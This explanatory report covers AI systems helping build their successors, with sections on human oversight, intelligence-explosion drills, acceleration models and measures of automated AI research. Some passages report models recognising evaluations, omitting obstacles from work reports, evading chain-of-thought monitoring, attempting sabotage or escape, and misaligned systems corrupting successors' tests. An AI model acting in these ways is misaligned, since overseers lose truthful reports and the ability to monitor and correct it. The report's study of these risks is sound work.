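# Governing AI systems that help build their successors: human oversight and intelligence-explosion drills

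## What it means for AI systems to help build their successors

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI systems at or near the current limit of capability. For most of the field's history, people did all the work of building such systems. AI systems now do a growing part of it, from writing code to running experiments, so each generation helps to make the next. A successor is a later AI system that an earlier one helped to design, train, test or improve. AI research automation means how much of AI development AI systems carry out and how little human direction they need.

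The share of the work that AI systems do matters because it affects human oversight, which is people's ability to see what AI systems do, understand it, and change or stop it in time. Oversight used to come almost automatically with the work, because a researcher who writes a program, runs it and puzzles over the output notices a good deal that nobody planned as a check. Once an AI system does those things, somebody has to deliberately arrange for a person to look.

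Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. One possible result is an intelligence explosion, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip their makers. The statistician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in a 1966 essay, reasoning that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. By mid-November 2026, no developer had shown that it could automate the whole process of building better AI systems.

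### From research question to release

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, gives the fullest public description of how people and AI divide the work of building new AI systems. Its success stories should carry less weight because the company is describing its own product, Claude, though the essay also openly describes what Claude does badly.

People still choose what to investigate at the start of work on a new model. Anthropic reports that Claude is far behind skilled staff at choosing goals, judging which results to trust and recognizing dead ends. Claude does better at the smaller choice of what to try next within an investigation. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone on a detour, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the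 session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked moments where the researcher's choice left room for improvement. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Coding is the part of AI development that AI systems have taken over most fully. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026. It mostly worked as an agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as code execution. Engineers set the goal and review the result. An automated Claude reviewer also reads each proposed change before it is added. Based on past incidents, Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind failures of its claude.ai service.

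AI systems can also run experiments, with people setting the target and the AI working out how to reach it. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the program, runs it, times it and tries again. Recent Claude models achieve much larger speed-ups than a skilled person does in four to eight hours. However, people chose the goal and the measure of success beforehand, and Anthropic warns against interpreting the result as a real-world speed-up in training.

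A model also needs training data. Developers long relied on text from the internet and demonstrations by human experts. Chan and colleagues describe a shift in mathematics and coding toward having models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeeded. This method suits subjects in which a computer can check answers quickly. It suits biology less well, because checking an answer there may require slow and costly work in the physical world. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for a system that is better at the subject than they are.

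The next stage is the training run, which can take three months or more. Engineers build and monitor the infrastructure, increasingly with help from AI agents. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days.

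Developers test the finished model's capabilities and behavior. AI systems also take part in this testing. OpenAI says that it uses agents in evaluating, training and securing future models. Testing works only if the model behaves the same way during tests as it would elsewhere and reports its work honestly, and recent results give some reason to doubt both. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes that model family's tests and risks, on November 17. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI reported in the card that GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger of the two models, showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing an evaluation and more often left obstacles it had met out of reports on its work.

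Developers often use a new AI system inside the company before releasing it to the public, and the model can start work on its successor during this internal deployment. A regulator who waits for the public launch could therefore miss the start of that work. Before OpenAI widened the internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, its programming tool, it evaluated the model's behavior, tightened the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the systems behind Anthropic's recent speed-up were models the company had not released.

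### Assistance, delegation and full automation

People use the phrase "AI building AI" for three different conditions, which causes much confusion. Under assistance, researchers do the work and use AI systems for parts of it, as when an engineer in 2023 asked a chatbot for a few lines of code and pasted them in. Under delegation, AI systems do most of the work while people set the direction and judge the results. Under full automation, an AI system designs, trains and tests its successor without people. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described full automation to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in May 2026: someone tells the system, "Make a better version of yourself," and it does so on its own.

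In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic delegated much of a research project to a group of Claude agents, but did not fully automate it. The agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings. Success was measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

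The three conditions describe individual pieces of work better than whole companies. A developer can delegate nearly all its coding to AI and still rely on people to decide what the code is for. Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* conflates the two when it moves from Claude's share of the codebase to models "actively coding their own successors." That statement is defensible for code, but it leaves out choosing problems and judging results, the stages where people still contribute most.

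The best outside evidence of how much AI contributes to one developer's work comes from METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. The Indian Express reports that METR found human researchers remain in control and much of the acceleration comes from their use of AI as a research assistant, with "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon." Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, in a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check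 these findings.

Anthropic's own ratings also show a mixture. It rated Claude as leading 26% of its research and development work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026) but rated none of the work as fully autonomous (EconoTimes, *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*, 2026). OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its risk framework, the first of its publicly released models to do so. A threshold is a measured level of capability or speed, fixed in advance, that calls for a stated action. Meeting this one means that OpenAI thinks the model can contribute a lot to AI research, not that the model has built a successor.

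A system can improve itself repeatedly without being in a runaway loop. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the technical literature, Wen (2026) argues that each gain must strengthen the capacity to produce later gains, which repeated optimization alone does not establish. He finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making the next ones, but he finds no demonstration of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Other researchers divide the range more finely. UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement* describes a September 2026 preprint whose scale runs from development under mainly human control to a system that improves its own process of improvement. One experiment on this path, A-Evolve-Training, slightly raised the test results of a modest-sized language model over four cycles. Peter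 Bentley of University College London doubted that this leads convincingly to full self-improvement, since systems that improve through feedback have existed for decades. For oversight, the coarser division is enough because it depends on who sets the direction and who judges the outcome.

### Three ways oversight can weaken

When AI takes over a task, people can lose both the chance to notice faults and the skill to recognize them. A bookkeeper who has let software close the accounts for ten years still signs them every month, but might not spot a wrong entry because she no longer handles the entries herself. Chan and colleagues expect something similar as researchers become less involved in AI development. Favaro and Clark quote one Anthropic employee who had written no code for about five months and another who described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up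 to anymore." Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, told Cybernews that engineers can become "rubber stamps" when they cannot check the agents' work in time. He would measure oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and grasp how serious it is, which seems a better test than whether somebody clicked "approve." The next generation of staff may also lack these skills. In the research agenda of its in-house institute, Anthropic (2026) asks how people will become experts if AI takes over the junior tasks they used to learn from.

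An AI system can also pass its faults on to its successor when it produces training data, writes code or grades tests for it. One such fault is misalignment, the pursuit of aims that the system's developers did not intend. If a misaligned system grades the tests, they may fail to catch the same fault in its successor. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of successors in this way, and Anthropic concedes that today's rare cases of misalignment could compound from one generation to the next, becoming more frequent and less understood. Neither points to a successor already corrupted by its predecessor. The behaviors that could contribute to this are less hypothetical. An agent that leaves obstacles out of its report on a training experiment gives its supervisors a false picture of the model they are building. Developers also monitor a model's chain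 of thought, the written reasoning it produces on the way to an answer, but the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades such monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests. He says that monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

The remaining danger is that AI development moves too fast for people to oversee it. If the owners of an apartment building meet once a month and their contractor takes down a wall a day, they still have a vote, but the wall is gone before they hold it. Anthropic notes that AI capabilities can advance in months, while regulators, insurers and infrastructure take years to respond. An intelligence explosion would widen that gap, since developers would face a rapid series of decisions about training and deploying ever more capable systems.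 The problem can begin inside the company, well before any law is involved. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and reviewers who hold up everyone else's work are under pressure to read faster or skip some of the code.

AI systems might repair some of this damage. Anthropic's automated reviewer finds bugs that good engineers missed, and AI could speed up safety research as well as other work. Chan and colleagues agree that it could speed up safety research, but they consider using AI reliably for oversight an unsolved problem and add that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee. Machine review also cannot remove every limit on pace. Favaro and Clark observe that more intelligence cannot make elections happen sooner than a constitution dictates.

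### The Anthropic Institute's four questions

The Anthropic Institute, the research group inside Anthropic that Clark heads, published its agenda on May 7, 2026. Most of it concerns jobs, security and the social effects of AI. A shorter part covers AI-driven research and includes four questions about automating AI research itself.

One governance question is how people can keep meaningful visibility into AI systems and control over them if those systems develop and improve themselves autonomously. The institute also asks what will eventually govern such systems, without specifying whether that would be a person, a law or another AI system. Elsewhere in the agenda, it asks how effectively AI can govern AI.

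The institute also asks how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion. It wants a tabletop exercise that "actually tests the decision-making of lab leadership, boards, and governments." In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their decisions as a scenario unfolds. A discussion that did not test these leaders' decisions would not meet the institute's standard, and neither would an exercise for engineers alone.

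The agenda's questions about telemetry, the automatic collection of measurements from a running system, include how to measure the overall pace of AI research and development, what instruments would be needed, and which measurements might give early warning of recursive self-improvement.

On controlling acceleration, the institute supposes that an intelligence explosion has already begun and asks at what points an intervention could slow or redirect it. It also asks whether governments or companies should hold the power to intervene, if intervention is possible at all. A drill depends heavily on these answers and those about telemetry, because players cannot rehearse a decision to slow down without knowing what signal would prompt it and who has the authority to act.

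The agenda poses questions without answering them, and the institute expects to revise them as evidence comes in. Axios called the launch partly "a positioning play" by a company that has built its brand on responsibility, but added that laboratories do not plan fire drills for problems they believe are decades away. These readings can both be true, because Anthropic has a commercial interest in looking careful and also has internal evidence about the pace of its research that outsiders mostly cannot see.

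## How fast progress could accelerate and how much time that leaves

Anyone planning an intelligence-explosion drill has to decide how long the simulated explosion lasts. If AI progress speeds up over five years, directors and legislators can respond much as they do now, but if it speeds up over five months, they will mostly have to rely on powers and plans they already have. Nobody can yet measure which is closer to the truth. Economists and AI researchers have built models to estimate dates, but small changes in the assumptions can move those dates by years.

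### How the feedback model works

Chan and colleagues model an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, meaning an AI system's algorithms, data and methods rather than the chips it runs on. They focus on software because a developer can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once, while new chips and data centers take years.

The model begins at full automation, after which better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers or more capable ones. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day. AI systems tested on research tasks lasting up to eight hours used about 500,000 tokens each. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues widen this to between 2 million and 200 million, assuming that expert-level systems would cost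 about as much to run as today's.

A growing workforce speeds up research, but new ideas also get harder to find. The balance between these two effects is called the returns to research effort, or r. If doubling the research effort doubles the quality of the software, r is 1. If it quadruples the quality, r is 2.

Suppose the software has just doubled in quality, and the AI workforce has doubled with it. If r is 1, the next doubling needs twice the effort to arrive as quickly as the last. The doubled workforce supplies that effort, so progress continues at a steady rate. If r is 0.8, keeping up the pace would take about 2.4 times the effort, so the next doubling takes longer and progress gradually slows. If r is 1.4, it would take only about 1.6 times the effort, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

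In the mathematical version, A is software quality and E is research effort:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra progress comes from adding researchers, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing λ by β gives r. Under full automation, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of software quality is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises as the software improves whenever λ is larger than β, that is, whenever r is above 1.

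The weak step is the claim that E grows in proportion to A. It holds if better software makes AI researchers cheaper to run, since a developer can then run more of them. It may not hold if better software makes them smarter instead, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one smarter researcher is worth.

### From r to a calendar

The values of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), whose central estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying exponents across the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an r of about 1.39.

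With those values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31%, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of improvement in training efficiency. The second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. Together, all nine take about 17 months. By then software is improving more than ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

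Putting other values of r into the same formula, by changing λ and leaving β alone, produces very different calendars.

| r | Doublings of software quality needed for a tenfold pace | Time after full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 3.7 | 9 months |
| 1.39 | 8.5 | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 16 | 2.6 years |
| 1.1 | 33 | 5 years |
| 1.0 | Never reaches it | Pace stays the same |
| 0.8 | Never reaches it | Each doubling takes 15% longer than the last |

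If r is 1.1, software would have to become about eight billion times better before progress became ten times faster, and physical limits might well stop the improvement first.

The same r can also produce different dates, because r is the ratio between λ and β, while the speed-up comes from the gap between them. Ho and Whitfill caution that the data cannot determine the two exponents separately, and they consider a λ above 1 unrealistic, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Lowering λ to 1 and adjusting β to keep r at 1.39 delays the tenfold pace from 17 months to 23. The tenfold pace could also arrive sooner, because the calculation starts at today's pace and millions of new researchers might raise it immediately.

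A board or legislature would benefit from knowing how much progress happens between its meetings. The next table follows the central case, where r is 1.39.

| Pace of software progress | Months after full automation | Time for one "year" of progress | Monthly board meetings in that "year" | "Years" of progress between annual legislative sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0 | 12 months | 12 | 1 |
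| Twice today's | 9.5 | 6 months | 6 | 2 |
| Five times | 15 | 10 weeks | 2 or 3 | 5 |
| Ten times | 17 | 5 weeks | 1 | 10 |

Most of the acceleration comes late. The pace of progress takes more than nine months to double, but only two months to rise from five times today's pace to ten times. A board that waited for a doubling before acting would have about seven more monthly meetings before the pace reached ten times today's. Two months after that, around month 19, the formula gives an infinite value for software quality, a sign that it no longer describes anything real.

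Faster progress would cause the most trouble for procedures with fixed timelines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration must give at least 15 days' notice of an advisory committee meeting. At ten times today's pace, five months of progress would happen in that time. The paper also describes a twentieth century running ten times faster, in which the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a different and much riskier course.

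These figures describe software progress, which is only part of AI progress. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a simulation by the research organization Forethought, assumes that half of recent progress came from software and half from more computing power. On that assumption, if computing power kept growing as it does now, a tenfold increase in the pace of software progress would make overall progress about 5.5 times as fast. A year's worth of overall progress at today's pace would then take nine or ten weeks, in which a board that meets monthly could meet twice.

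### What could slow the loop

Diminishing returns are already part of r, so the argument is over whether r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's 90% credible intervals, the ranges that their statistical model gives a 90% probability of containing r, are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1. They measured research effort mainly by the number of papers published in each field, which misses ideas borrowed from elsewhere. Language models, for instance, rely on a technique inspired by work in computer vision. Counting more of this outside effort might raise the estimates of r, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than research inside companies.

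A different problem could mean that the true r is lower than estimated. The historical data come from years when compute was growing rapidly, and Chan and colleagues point out that some progress credited to software may have been possible only because of the extra compute. The formula was also designed for economies that grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill doubt that it works for a research workforce that grows by orders of magnitude, since some discoveries have to come one after another no matter how many researchers there are.

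The need for compute to run experiments is the most serious objection to the 17-month calendar. Researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and in this model the workforce grows while the supply of chips does not. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, AI researchers might get by with the existing chips by designing each test more carefully. Otherwise, adding researchers would do little to speed up progress, because they would all have to share the same chips.

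Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from AI companies to estimate how well labor can substitute for compute, and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, labor substitutes well, so AI systems that help build their successors could keep accelerating progress. In the other, they assume that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems. Labor then hardly substitutes for compute, and a larger workforce achieves little without more chips. They acknowledge that their data are limited.

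Ho and Whitfill also consider a case between those extremes, in which labor can partly replace compute. They estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of the research input, which cuts the effective value of r by two-thirds, from their range of 1.2 to 1.9 down to roughly 0.4 to 0.6. At those values, the acceleration in the worked example never happens. A planner who uses the 17-month figure therefore also assumes that compute does not limit research in this way.

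Even if a compute bottleneck eventually limits AI progress, progress could speed up dangerously first. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post with nearly the same title as Whitfill and Wu's paper, examines a common economic formula in which compute and labor each limit the other. With one standard setting, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. That rules out an endless explosion, but a board that meets monthly would still face two to three years' worth of progress, at the original pace, between meetings.

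The evidence is mixed on whether experiments must grow with the largest systems. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and check. More efficient algorithms do not solve this by themselves, because they make the largest training runs more efficient too, so the experiments stay just as small by comparison. But researchers can already predict some features of large systems from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think further research could improve those predictions.

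**Data** may limit some subjects much more than others. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even today's rate of progress beyond 2028. Data may limit AI research less because a computer can quickly check many of the results, as in coding and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration in such subjects is more likely in the near term than a broad one that also reaches messier work. A government that looked for an intelligence explosion only in the wider economy could miss a narrow one.

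**Tasks that AI cannot yet do** could hold up the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating two effects of better technology. Gains in efficiency provide more AI labor for tasks that AI can already do, while gains in capability reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. If capability stalls, gains in efficiency are worth less and less. The model omits limits on compute for experiments and training, so it cannot show that an intelligence explosion would overcome those limits too.

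*When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson and his co-authors, offers some support for the idea that automation could overcome this bottleneck. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the remaining human tasks need not prevent an explosion if the automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough. This result shows what is possible in principle, but nobody has good data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they will matter.

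Cunningham and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI improves only some parts of the process. Progress speeds up until the other parts become the main constraint, and then slows down again. Some parts also have little room to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's potential, making it perfect can only double its speed. Progress could therefore come in spurts, and overseers might wrongly conclude from a slowdown that the danger has passed.

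Long training runs limit how quickly each generation of AI can follow the last. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time each round of self-improvement takes the generation time. He uses an old example in which AI researchers make computers faster, and faster computers speed up the researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, computing speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3, 3, 3 months and so on, and computing speed never becomes infinite. Ord proves that the same is true for any minimum generation time, however much the AI improves in each generation.

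The worked example hits this limit early, because each doubling from the third on takes less than the three months that a large training run can last. Developers might get around this by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that more efficient algorithms could also keep shortening training runs and experiments. Ord doubts that improving an existing model is enough on its own, because this changes only a small part of the system. He also expects every method to reach some minimum time.

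Even so, a floor on generation time would not keep progress slow. Ord expects growth to accelerate as AI replaces slower human work, then continue at a very fast but steady rate, and finally level off. If each training run brought several doublings, overseers would face fewer decisions, each about a much larger jump in capability. Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, which would at least show how close they were to the floor. Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity than the other papers do, 1 + λ − β.

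### Whether the loop already sustains itself

The calendar above begins at full automation, but acceleration could become self-sustaining earlier, while people still do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems can keep speeding up progress without more human researchers or more training compute. In September 2026, they estimated that this had not happened yet.

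They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests. Making software about 2.7 times more efficient adds roughly 6.5 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must increase research effort enough to produce the next improvement of the same size. That requires about 15% more research productivity per point. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

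The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. More recently, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to about 9% a point, while 15% a point would have meant roughly a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, which would put the true return even further below the threshold.

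That margin is less safe than it looks. The calculation assumes an r of 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. The threshold would fall to about 11% with Chan and colleagues' average of 1.39, and to about 8% with 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range. At 8%, the loop would already be sustaining itself. The papers measure research effort differently, so this comparison is rough. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the return has been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

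Money and politics could also change the result. More capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, and this wider loop could relieve the compute bottleneck. But local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

Forecasts of when acceleration might arrive vary just as widely. Extrapolating from recent trends, Chan and colleagues tentatively project that AI systems will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave 8%. The METR study's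 forecasts predate the coding agents that now do much of the work at frontier developers.

### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. They found participants through published papers, conference workshops, professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to, nine were academics, and the other five came from other companies and nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

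Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Participants disagreed much more about how it would happen. Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path through steady improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Participants raised compute as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and they often expected the second to be harder for AI.

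Field and colleagues attribute part of this divide to where people work. Employees of frontier developers see unreleased systems and discuss these scenarios regularly, while some academics felt that raising the subject could harm their reputation. Neither group is neutral. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, the companies want to impress investors, and academic culture rewards criticism.

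The participants also disagreed about whether companies would release their best research systems to the public. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep these systems for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. In 17 interviews, participants worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

The study is better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and about one in seven took part, and those already interested in the subject may have been more likely to accept. The first author developed the categories alone, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts, with no second human coder to measure agreement. The interviews took place before most of the automation that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026, so some participants may have since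 changed their minds.

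## Measuring how much AI research is done by AI

Good measurements could settle part of this disagreement, but few exist. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Almost all of that evidence comes from what companies choose to publish.

Anthropic and OpenAI published a good deal on this subject in 2026. The figures that are easiest to collect, such as lines of code, are the least useful for judging whether AI is speeding up its own development. The overall pace of progress is a much better indicator, but it is much harder to measure.

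### Share of code

Anthropic measures the share of lines added to its main codebase that it can attribute to Claude. This share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched a research preview of Claude Code, its programming agent. By May 2026 it was above 80%. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code, which the 80% figure excludes. The 80% figure may be a slight undercount because the attribution system has gaps and automatic generators produce some of the remaining lines.

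AI can write a high share of the code without having taken over the same share of the work. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, so at least seven of every eight lines were additional to what the engineer used to produce, whoever wrote them. If Claude wrote 80% of the total, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times what the engineer merged per day in 2024.

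Some of the extra code is valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic cites this as work that would not have happened otherwise, so counting it as four years of saved labor would exaggerate how much faster the company's planned research is going.

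Lines of code also measure quantity, not quality, and a model that writes three lines where one would do raises its own share. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The share is also limited as a warning sign because it cannot go above 100%. A company that already gets nearly all its code from AI could automate the rest of its research without the share rising much.

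### Tasks that agents finish without help

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition does not specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may get, so outsiders would struggle to judge whether OpenAI has met its goal.

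The figures published with the announcement are more useful. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks from its researchers, and grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

That figure covers only successful tasks. If agents succeeded at 70% of these tasks and needed help with half of the successes, they would have finished 35% of all tasks alone. OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may well have been the messier ones.

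Anthropic's reported result looks much better. On the most open-ended tasks its staff gave Claude Code, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A separate Claude model judged the sessions and counted as successes only those in which Claude clearly succeeded without corrections. OpenAI's successes include tasks where a person intervened. The companies also sort tasks by difficulty differently, so we can't use these figures to tell whose agents are more independent.

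Even within one company, corrections may fall because the agent is making fewer mistakes or because its users have stopped looking for them. A developer could tell these apart by planting known errors in some of the finished work and counting how many its reviewers catch. Staff also learn which tasks are safe to delegate, which raises the success rate even if the model stays the same. The rate falls when they start delegating harder problems.

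Both companies also publish measures of how much their agents run. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the people's. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

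An agent's running time is a poor measure of how much research it completes. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to OpenAI's count. If agents become cheaper, researchers might run ten on a task instead of two and keep only the best answer, which would multiply the agent-workdays without producing more finished research.

Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI treats this as a less obvious sign that agents are solving real problems, and people have little reason to distort this measure. But office hours also gave colleagues a chance to notice problems with an experiment, and lower attendance means fewer of those chances.

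Fixed tests avoid the problem of changing workloads. Anthropic tests how much Claude can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. The comparison between models is meaningful, but the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was.

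Fixed tests also become less useful as AI systems improve. CORE-Bench tests whether AI systems can reproduce published research from the original code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later, they were close to the maximum score, so the test could no longer measure much improvement.

### How much direction people still give

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, a prototype that the company introduced in September 2026, measures how closely people direct the work. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. Mint describes the upper levels:

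| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large portions of a task | Direct it closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Supervise |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds the problem, decides what to do, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing |

Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, to estimate how much of its AI research and development fell at each level. It acknowledged in its September post that its own models made the ratings. In August, 26% of the work was rated AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was rated AL3 or AL4, and none was rated AL5.

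The word "leads" has caused some confusion. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* describes Claude as "directing" more than a quarter of the company's research and development. At AL4, a person still provides the prompt and supervises, so people direct the work. AL4 also doesn't measure how good the supervision is. An engineer could be supervising at AL4 whether they read everything one agent produces or glance at the output of 40.

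The rise from almost nothing to 26% in six months could come from a fairly small improvement in the models. More than 60% of the work was at AL3 in August, just below the level that counts as leading. If much of the work was already near that boundary in February, slightly better models could have moved a lot of it past the boundary at once. The same could happen again with the work that remains at AL3.

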